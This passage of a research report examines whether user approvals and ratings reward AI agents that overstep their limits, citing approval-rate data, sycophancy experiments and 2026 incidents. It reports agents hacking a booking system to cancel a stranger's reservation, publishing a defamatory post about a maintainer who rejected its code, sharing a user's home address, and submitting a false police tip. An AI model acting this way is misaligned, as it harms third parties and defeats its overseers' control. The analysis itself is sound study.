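Participants also objected less when the assistant offered something specific. Before the simulated day began, they said how they would want an assistant to handle eight hypothetical actions. In the rules group, the assistant later asked about the matching extra in 56 cases where the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The PRISM participants showed a similar gap between the qualities they said mattered and the reasons they gave for their choices. A survey of what people want from agents would therefore predict more refusals than people actually make.

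Nobody in Yan's experiment stood to lose real money or have their real messages read, which probably made approval easier. Any harm would also have fallen mainly on the user, so we can't infer from the results whether people would approve something that harmed a stranger. At the end, participants reviewed each completed action and marked it "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Yan does not report those answers, which would show how many approvals people regretted.

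### What users do with real agents

People using real agents refuse far less often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

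Users approve more freely as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's summary of an earlier Anthropic study reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic described the change as a gradual build-up of trust. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people who always wanted the agent to have more independence and eventually found the setting.

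Experienced users still pay attention, though. The same study found that as users gain experience, the rate at which they interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan sets out the whole job in one place before work begins, so it is easier to judge, and rejecting it wastes less work.

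*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows much the same thing in coding logs. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, which may help explain why so few people on Reddit complain about agents asking too many questions.

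The 46% includes all objections, because Baumann and colleagues don't separate overreach from ordinary mistakes. Some of the objections were to overreach. In one example, a user asked for an edit to a project's introductory file, and the agent started installing software. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Users were especially likely to interrupt when the agent had finished planning and was about to start work. That moment accounted for 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption but only 0.1% of all actions.

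Most sessions ended well even though users objected often. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. A developer who collected feedback after every turn would therefore see many complaints, but would see mostly satisfied users if they looked only at the outcome. The choice of feedback matters because some developers, including the coding company Cursor, have trained models on users' responses.

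The developers in Baumann and colleagues' data are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The logs also tend to miss sessions where the user abandoned all of the agent's work, so the feedback most likely to be missing is also about the harshest a user can give.

### Endorsement or inattention?

Users may approve so many prompts because they review each proposed action and find it acceptable, or because they are tired of being asked and approve without reading. The 97% approval rate fits both explanations, since even a careful user would approve about 97% of prompts if 97 out of 100 concerned routine commands.

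To get around this problem, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

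Those approvals are hard to interpret as endorsement, since the command was dangerous and offered the testers nothing. The decline over the session also looks a lot like fatigue. But Anthropic published the result to support a product change. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to protect, so real users may well be more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

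The evidence from professional code review is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the first half of 2025, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

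Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much work, or they had fallen into the habit of approving. They favour habit, combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This is fairly weak evidence, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study didn't directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approval, but it uses the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

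Baumann and colleagues' data point more towards inattention. Users kept 65% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line. The two kinds of session may have involved different projects, but the higher acceptance doesn't seem to have come from closer inspection.

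Yan's experiment is the best evidence that some approval is genuine. Participants saw a plain description of each action and faced at most 18 prompts. Those who faced the most prompts approved the fewest extra actions, the opposite of what we would expect if fatigue were driving their decisions. Fatigue may take more than 18 prompts to set in. But participants refused most of the extras and accepted nearly all the necessary actions, so they were evidently reading the prompts, and they still approved quite a few actions they hadn't requested.

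On balance, a click on one prompt among dozens is very weak evidence that the user endorses the action, much weaker than approval of a plan or of a clearly described extra. Fewer and clearer prompts should help users catch oversteps they would object to, but they won't change the mind of someone who understands the overstep and likes the result, so that case needs a different remedy. A log that records only "approved" doesn't show whether the user missed the overstep or accepted it.

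Permission prompts are becoming less common. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with paid testers, so it probably improves safety. But users will see fewer actions before they happen, and more of their feedback will depend on the result and on what the agent tells them about how it got there.

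## Do people judge rule-breaking more kindly when they benefit from it?

People are generally more lenient towards someone who breaks a rule when they themselves benefit. Psychologists have found this in many experiments, and marketing researchers have found that customers who get illicit favours from staff give the business higher satisfaction scores. Almost all of this evidence is about people judging other people. The studies that involve machines are closer to the case of AI agents in some ways, but none of them had users rate an agent that had just helped them at a stranger's expense.

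### Leniency towards a helpful rule-breaker

In *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions* (2014), the psychologists Konrad Bocian and Bogdan Wojciszke reported three experiments in which participants watched someone else break a rule or cheat for gain. Participants judged the behaviour immoral, but were much more lenient when they gained from it themselves. Those who gained also liked the rule-breaker more, which accounted for their leniency, while changes in mood did not.

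So people can show this bias without deciding that cheating is fine. That matters for agents because users aren't asked for a moral judgment when they rate one. A user who likes the agent better after it has helped them can press "approve" without considering whether it behaved well.

The finding has held up in later experiments whose predictions and analysis the researchers fixed in advance. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, found it reliably across six studies with 1,680 people. Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek (2024), in *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments*, found it with 194 people and again with 193, although its strength depended on whether the rule-breaker was a hypocrite. Bocian and Miazek (2026), in *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, ran three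 experiments with 1,473 people to test whether traits such as greed affect how prone people are to the bias. But Bocian is an author of all these papers, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would add more than another from the same group.

Miazek and Bocian also tested whether the bias grows when people have to answer quickly or do a second task at the same time, and found no consistent sign that it does. It should grow if people start from a selfish gut reaction and then correct it by thinking. Giving users longer to think before they rate an agent would therefore probably not help much.

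Telling people about the bias may work better, but the evidence is mixed. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports that, in a study of 668 participants, the bias disappeared among those who had first learned about it. Holding people accountable for their judgements made no difference in three other studies with 2,239 participants. A final study of 641 people found no evidence that combining the two approaches reduced the bias, which makes the first result look less secure. Participants held accountable in these experiments faced no outside scrutiny or consequences, so stricter accountability, such as having to explain oneself to the person who lost out, might still reduce the bias.

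People don't seem to notice this bias in themselves. *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior*, a review chapter, describes how people often think their moral evaluations are objective even when their own interests have shaped them. This makes it hard to learn about the bias by asking people. *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Behavior* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) reports two more experiments, in which people judged acts they only read about or imagined. Those judgements depended mostly on norms and much less on self-interest.

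Asking people in a survey "how would you feel if your agent cancelled a stranger's booking?" may therefore make them look more principled than they would be if they really benefited. An agent's user falls between the two kinds of experiment. Bird read about the cancellation in a message, much as a survey participant reads a scenario, and didn't see it happen, but his new place on the waitlist was real. He should show the bias if it comes from the real benefit, but he might not if it comes from seeing the act. The experiments don't separate these two possibilities.

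### When the gamble pays off

An agent that oversteps is often taking a risk. For example, it might delete a folder without being sure what the folder contains. The decision is equally reckless whether the folder held junk or the only copy of someone's passwords, but few users would rate it the same way in both cases, which psychologists call outcome bias.

There is good evidence that people judge a decision as more sensible when it turns out well, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey first showed this in 1988 with 20 participants, who evaluated medical decisions after learning the results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome and so couldn't compare the two. Decisions that ended well were rated 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than the same decisions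 ending badly. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw the good outcome would give a higher rating than someone who saw the bad one about 71 to 78 times in 100. Baron and Hershey had also found the bias in people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

The evidence about ethical judgements is less reliable. *No harm, no foul* (Gino, Moore and Bazerman, 2008) reported six studies in which people condemned the same questionable behaviour more when it ended badly, even if the outcome was due to chance. They also punished it more harshly, even when they had thought it acceptable before learning the outcome. A related 2010 paper, *Nameless Harmless = Blameless*, reported similar results in five studies. It also reported that people judge an act more harshly when they can identify its victim. That would be directly relevant to AI agents, whose users seldom know whom the agents have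 displaced.

But Max Bazerman, who co-wrote both papers, has since disowned the later one. He stated on Many Co-Authors, a site that records where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from, that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He had never had access to the raw data. He also took part in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which repeated one of the paper's studies and did not confirm the original result in its main analysis. This does not refute the six earlier studies, which appeared in a separate paper, but it is a good reason to rest the argument on the medical experiments instead.

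Those experiments are enough to raise a problem for feedback. If users rate results, an agent whose gambles usually succeed will get good ratings for gambling. Outcome bias should also make users very harsh when a gamble fails and harms them. But when it harms someone else, the user typically sees only the good outcome.

### Sweethearting, or the customer who gets a favour

Frontline staff sometimes give customers free or discounted goods and services without authority and with the customer's knowledge, a practice retailers call sweethearting. For example, a cashier might scan one item and let a friend leave with two. Of all the human evidence, sweethearting is the closest match to a user rating an agent that broke a rule on their behalf, because the customer who benefits also fills in the satisfaction survey.

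Brady, Voorhees and Brusco (2012), in *Service Sweethearting*, were the first to study sweethearting. They surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of those employees' customers, so they could link employees' behavior to their own customers' opinions of the firm. The employee survey showed that features of the job, social motives and pay encouraged sweethearting, while some personal traits discouraged it. The customer survey showed that it raised the firm's ratings for satisfaction, loyalty and willingness to recommend by as much as 9%.

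Brady and colleagues also found that favours raised customers' opinion of the firm entirely by making them more satisfied with the employee. Once the analysis took that satisfaction into account, favours had no separate connection with what customers thought of the firm. This closely matches Bocian and Wojciszke's laboratory finding that a benefit made people like the rule-breaker, and the liking made them lenient. The firm therefore gets very little for the money it loses on favours, because the customer's goodwill depends on an employee it would sack if it knew about them. A manager who relied on the survey might promote that employee instead.

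In the gym case, the agent is like the cashier and Bird is like the customer, but two differences make the problem worse with agents. First, a shop loses money when its employees are generous, so it has good reason to investigate a suspiciously good score by counting stock or watching the till. When an agent gives away a stranger's reservation, the agent's developer gets the good rating and loses nothing, because the person who loses the reservation has no dealings with it. Second, customer loyalty is worth more to the developer than to the shop, because the developer is selling the agent itself. Customers who return for a particular cashier may follow that cashier to another shop, but users who return for a particular agent keep using the developer's product.

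Other differences suggest that the sweethearting figures exaggerate what would happen with agents. The customers willingly took part, and some may have received favours because they were already friendly with the employee and happy with the service. A survey can't fully distinguish this from favours making customers more satisfied. A business bore the loss, and many people who would accept a free coffee at a chain's expense would be ashamed to push a neighbour off a waitlist. The 9% figure was also the top of the range.

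Even so, 9% could matter a lot when a company is choosing between two versions of a product that are otherwise about equally good. It also appeared in ordinary satisfaction scores, which are closer than moral judgements to what developers collect.

Satisfaction scores have a further weakness when customers can't assess the work. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) recommends tying staff rewards to ratings in restaurants, salons and coffee shops, where customers are mostly buying friendliness and speed. For car repair, healthcare or financial advice, it warns that these rewards may discourage technical work that customers won't appreciate. Editing code or managing accounts is much more like repairing cars than serving coffee, so users may give an agent little credit for keeping within its limits, even when they would gain nothing from it crossing them.

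### Machines that put their owner first

People may say they want machines to treat everyone fairly and then buy the one that favours them. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) showed this using six online surveys, with 1,928 participants in total, about self-driving cars facing an unavoidable crash. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

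People answered differently as customers. Participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. People also did not want the government to require every car to minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a rule and 59 without it.

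This supports the part of the hypothesis about product choice. A developer who followed sales would build the second kind of car, even though the public's stated principles favor the first. Each customer might still sincerely prefer a world where everyone's car was impartial, so buying the second kind would not be simple hypocrisy.

These surveys are quite remote as evidence about agents, though. A car that protects its passengers isn't breaking a rule, and impartiality meant sacrificing the participant's own life and a relative's. Someone who refuses to make that sacrifice might still be willing to wait for a gym class. The surveys were also hypothetical, and Bocian and Wojciszke's work on imagined acts suggests that people can judge hypothetical cases differently from real ones.

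In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how much dishonesty people will request from a machine when real money is at stake. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people watched a die roll and reported the number, earning more for higher reports. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves.

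Other participants had a machine do the reporting. Some wrote explicit rules for it, some chose examples for it to learn from, and some set its goal on a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. The people who set a goal were the most dishonest, and only 12% to 16% of them stayed honest. They never had to tell the machine to lie, and the vagueness of the instruction seems to have made cheating much more comfortable.

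A rating is even vaguer. If Bird had pressed thumbs up after reading that he was now third, he would not have been telling anyone to cancel strangers' reservations, but training on that rating might have taught an agent to do so. Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked for in advance, not how they rated it afterwards, and the cheating took money only from a research budget. But their result makes it harder to argue that ordinary decency will keep users from rewarding overreach, because the same population was almost entirely honest when they had to type a false number to cheat.

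People can also shift blame to the AI. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people hold AI morally responsible for a transgression when they committed it themselves, but not when someone else did. It is unclear how this affects feedback, because a user who blames the agent might rate it lower, or might feel less guilty and enjoy the result.

### AI that takes the user's side

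The best experiments on how beneficiaries rate AI concern sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter their users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when an AI supports them in a quarrel. The user gains reassurance rather than money or a place in a queue, and the outsider is the other person in the quarrel.

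In the first part of the study, eleven leading models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate collection of harmful behaviour, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

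Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

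| Effect of the supportive AI | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The figures are points on seven-point scales. Users gave better ratings to the AI that made them less willing to put things right with someone else. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones. The other person might well have rated the AI differently.

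Converting such a gap into a share of comparisons shows what it would mean for a reward model. The uncertainty that Cheng and colleagues report for the real conflicts implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A gap of 0.46 points is about a third of that, so a random person from the supportive group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of ln(59/41), or roughly 0.36. The difference is modest, and it is only approximate because each person rated a single version rather than comparing both. But training can amplify it, and developers have seen ordinary chatbots become more flattering, most famously GPT-4o.

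One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also addresses whether findings about people apply to AI. Participants read the same replies, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. They rated the quality of replies labelled human 0.64 points higher, but under both labels they gave higher ratings to replies that took the user's side. This experiment was new in the published paper, and its results matched those of the two experiments in the 2025 preprint.

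However, the comparison is seriously limited by the lack of a neutral AI, which was left out partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The critical AI disapproved of what the user had done, and people may simply dislike being told off. An agent can respect a waitlist without lecturing anyone, by reporting that the class is full and offering to watch for a cancellation. These experiments don't show that users would rate it lower for that.

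Newer work suggests that people don't always want agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third 40% of the time and the first about 32% of the time.

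This fits poorly with the idea that users reward whatever pleases them. But the dilemmas weren't the participants' own, so none of them had behaved badly or stood to lose face. When Park and colleagues asked about using the advisers for new tasks, preferences moved back towards the adviser that agreed on everything. People also became warier as the AI gained more control: 12% wanted none of the advisers for consultation, compared with 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. Participants made these choices before seeing any result, as they did when refusing permissions in Yan's experiment. Someone who would not have authorised an agent to act may still be pleased after it has acted.

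### Would the same people reward an agent?

Each line of research has some features of the gym case and lacks others.

| Study | What the person stood to gain | Did a machine act? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bocian and Wojciszke | A benefit from somebody else's rule-breaking | No | Moral judgement |
| Brady and colleagues | Free or discounted goods | No | Satisfaction, loyalty and recommendations |
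| Bonnefon and colleagues | Safety, in an imagined crash | Only in imagination | Moral views and willingness to buy |
| Köbis and colleagues | Small sums of money | Yes | Dishonesty requested in advance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Being told they were right | It only talked | Ratings, trust and willingness to return |

The case for extending these findings to AI agents is strongest where the incentives match. A customer who gets an unauthorized discount from a cashier and a user whose agent jumped a queue both receive something they weren't entitled to. Both then report how satisfied they are, while whoever lost out has no say. Replacing the cashier with software doesn't obviously remove the customer's reason to be pleased. Cheng and colleagues' result on human and AI labels makes it less likely that people hold machines to an entirely different standard.

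The evidence is weaker on the size of the effect. People can judge a violation more leniently without approving of it. Someone might severely condemn cancelling a stranger's booking when they gain nothing from it and only mildly condemn it when they benefit, yet in both cases prefer an agent that left the booking alone. Bocian and Wojciszke's results don't show which agent such a person would choose. Training acts on that choice, so even with a large bias in moral judgement, feedback could still favour the agent that left the booking alone.

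Guilt may well keep it there. Bird tried to have the cancellation reversed, and most of Köbis and colleagues' participants would not lie in their own words. In both cases the wrong was explicit, so honest reporting by agents would be valuable even if only the user read it. Guilt should also be stronger when an individual loses out than when a supermarket or a university's research fund does.

Fear of getting into trouble could have a similar effect, but these studies barely test it because nobody in them risked a lawsuit, a ban from the gym or an awkward conversation. A business customer whose agent breaks into a supplier's system has much more at stake than someone accepting a free coffee, and might rate the agent very badly even if the break-in was useful. But that fear depends on the chance of getting caught, so it would have little effect on ratings when the harm is small and falls on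 strangers who never learn that an agent was involved.

An experiment could test the inference directly. Researchers would give people an agent and a real task with a modest prize. They would randomly vary whether the agent succeeds by taking something from another participant, succeeds fairly, or stops at the limit and explains why. Everyone would see a report and rate the agent with the same button, but only some reports would mention the other participant. Comparing ratings of the unfair success and the honest failure would show whether benefit outweighs disapproval, and comparing ratings between the two kinds of report would show how much they depend on users knowing about the other participant.

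## How do enthusiasts and affected third parties judge the same act?

In the best-known cases from 2026, people whose agents had wronged somebody else usually disapproved, but fairly mildly. The people who were wronged often didn't know what had happened, but those who did were angrier than the users. These cases can't show whether users were mild because they liked AI agents or because somebody else was the one wronged. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but nobody seems to have run one.

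### Reactions to the gym booking

Andrew Bird tried to undo the cancellation and called the episode a warning, but he said in remarks quoted by Engadget, "I didn't beat myself up about it." The article's writer wasn't sure how Bird could have used the agent more responsibly. Bird had only wanted a gym class, and few people would think to add "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list" to the request.

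Bystanders disagreed about whether the agent had gone wrong. The AI commentator Andrew Curran described it as "perfectly aligned to" Bird. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, treated the event as an example of goal misalignment, because Bird had not approved the agent's methods. The agent was working only for Bird, so Curran has a point, but "perfectly" is too strong because Bird himself tried to undo the result.

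Both descriptions are about whether the agent did what Bird wanted, and they leave out the stranger's loss. Bill Simpson-Young, who runs the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety research organisation, raised a concern that doesn't depend on what Bird wanted. He pointed out that the internet runs on software with many security flaws, which capable agents can now find quickly and in large numbers.

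The coverage includes a user's opinion and several bystanders' opinions, but not the stranger's.

### An agent attacks a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, by contrast, knew what an agent had done to him and could respond publicly. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote in the discussion of its code, which Willison reproduced. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

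On his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh called the post a "hit piece" meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He considered it a case of misaligned AI and a serious warning about blackmail by agents.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that The Shamblog published, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" in which an agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little supervision. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reaction to its post about Shambaugh, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator denied commissioning the post or reading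 it beforehand, and apologised. Shambaugh thought the apology was half-hearted. The operator had kept the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

If the statement is accurate, the operator's entire response to a public attack on a named person was a five-word correction. The operator disapproved so mildly that a developer reading the conversation could easily have mistaken the correction for a comment on tone. The operator's earlier messages had also encouraged the agent to act without asking. No single developer could have read the whole exchange, because the operator switched between models from several companies.

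The statement may not be accurate. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it at 5%. His best evidence for autonomy is the activity record in The Shamblog, which shows the agent working around the clock for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. If the operator did direct the attack, the operator fully endorsed what Shambaugh considered defamation, and the two disagreed even more than it appears from the statement.

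Shambaugh had been experimenting with Claude Code on his own machine and following OpenClaw's spread with interest, so his anger is hard to attribute to a general dislike of AI agents. Being the target seems a better explanation.

### Whose side the commenters took

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. He did not count them, and no other figure is available. He noticed that people generally took the agent's side when they had followed a link straight to its post, but not when they had read his account or the full discussion of the code.

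None of these commenters stood to gain anything, yet their judgement seems to have depended on whose version of events they read. An agent's user normally reads the agent's version, so some of users' leniency may come from what the agent tells them rather than from self-interest.

A proper count of comments would not have settled much either, because the result would depend heavily on where the comments appeared. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Reddit communities that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI. The largest anti-AI community in the study received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months. Reactions there would probably be very different from those on a forum for people who run agents.

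The technology site Ars Technica outraged many software developers when its coverage of Shambaugh's story attributed quotes to him that an AI had made up. One of Shambaugh's readers commented that some of the same developers were telling people not to bother reading AI-written code, and that they seemed to feel differently when AI was "done to them". This is only a blog comment, but it describes people whose enthusiasm for AI stayed the same when they went from using it to being affected by it.

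### When the enthusiast pays

A case from September 2026 shows how an enthusiast reacts when an agent acts against his interests. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, told him that Robb was there.

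Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he never allowed Muse to share it. His verdict, quoted in TechRadar's headline *‘You gotta never do that again’*, was much harsher than Bird's. Both men were early adopters trying out a new tool, so enthusiasm alone doesn't make people tolerant. The obvious difference between the two cases is that Robb was the person his agent had exposed.

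Meta had tried to prevent this kind of complaint. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the company designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions but not for smaller ones, so that people would not approve everything by reflex. After the keyboard sale, Meta responded that Muse usually asks for permission, according to Constantin's *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026).

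The outsider in this case was the buyer, Usman. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the account he gave the Guardian. He waited outside the building for 20 minutes with his wife and daughter, gave up, and an hour later received a message apologising for having "got tied up". He thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. Until Robb contacted him a day later, he could have blamed only Robb, who knew as little as he did. The two later made amends.

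Meta can train its models on Muse users' interactions unless they opt out, as the reporter Katie Paul noted at the launch. Robb's annoyance could therefore have reached Meta as feedback even if he had never gone public. Usman could not have complained to Meta about Muse that night, because he didn't know he was dealing with it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote on the form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model did this during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, with no customer involved, so Anthropic was in the user's position and the police were the affected third party.

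CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Officials then met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Anthropic called the impact of this and similar incidents minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), though it also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

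Anthropic and the police were judging different things, and both could be right. Anthropic was assessing the damage, which was small because the tip was filtered out as spam before any detective saw it, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) explains. The police were assessing how long the company had taken to notice that its model was interfering with a murder inquiry. The spam filter limited the damage but did not make the model's behaviour more acceptable. Outsiders have good reason to care about that distinction, since the next false tip might get through.

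### Maintainers write their own rules

Unlike most outsiders, open-source maintainers can refuse an agent's work. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code contribution, mainly to limit the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken. An agent that completed it would satisfy its operator but take the task away from the beginners it was meant for.

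Some of Shambaugh's readers disagreed. One argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code for its technical faults rather than because an agent wrote it, and considered the agent a victim. The maintainers did later decide that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so the code would have been rejected on technical grounds too. But the objection shows that people can disagree about whether a boundary is legitimate, as well as about whether an agent should have respected it.

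Wikipedia's volunteers have had a similar dispute. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that responded to its ban with several angry blog posts. In one, it insisted, "I wrote those articles." Another of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents the equivalent of $100 for each submission. A fee would at least make operators help pay for the review of their agents' work, although another reader worried that a determined agent might extort the money from someone.

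Rules like these matter because maintainers seldom give agents any written feedback. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 90.6% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) had no recorded review comments. The figure was 98.2% for OpenAI's Codex. Copilot was the exception, averaging 1.31 comments from people and 1.25 from bots per request.

A maintainer who left no comment on a pull request may have accepted it, closed it or never looked at it. Some requests probably went to the agent user's own project, where there was no outsider to object. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues that found automated agents do a substantial share of the reviewing that does take place. The people involved often steer the agent rather than judge its code independently. A developer who wanted to learn from maintainers' reactions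 would find few of them written down and would have to work out which came from people with no stake in the agent's success.

### Do frequent users have different standards?

Research on attitudes to AI gives only indirect answers. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) measured how far people regarded 14 kinds of AI as moral agents, meaning capable of acting rightly or wrongly. People more familiar with AI did not give significantly different answers once the analysis accounted for how much of a mind they thought each system had. This is slight evidence against the idea that enthusiasts judge machines by a different standard from other people. But participants did not judge any agent that had broken a rule for its user.

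For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people, including some who did not use language models. Only about a third brought up bad behaviour when they talked about what the models were and how they used them. They complained mainly about false information and about AI appearing where they didn't want it. Banks then showed participants seven invented conversations in which a chatbot broke a moral norm. In one, the chatbot locked a worker out of all leisure activities for 48 hours to help them meet a deadline.

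In all seven conversations, the person the chatbot wronged or defied was its own user. The interviews are therefore evidence of how people see an AI that turns on them, but not of how they see one that helps them at a neighbour's expense.

Outsiders may also expect more of machines than of people. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in the job of upholding existing rules, because they assumed that an AI had no ulterior motives. That assumption is reasonable for a system that checks suppliers for forced labour, but much less so for an agent trying to get its owner into a full class. Someone who expects impartial rule-following might be especially shocked to lose a booking to an agent, though the studies didn't test this.

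It is also unclear whom outsiders would blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied whether a human gave the instruction and an AI carried it out, or the other way round. Participants generally saw the human as more responsible for the result and more blameworthy in either role. However, earlier studies that Banks cites found that people blame AI more than humans for similar behaviour. If the newer result holds for agents, a displaced gym-goer would be angrier with Bird than with Anthropic, and would complain to someone who has no control over how the model is trained.

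### How these cases reached the news

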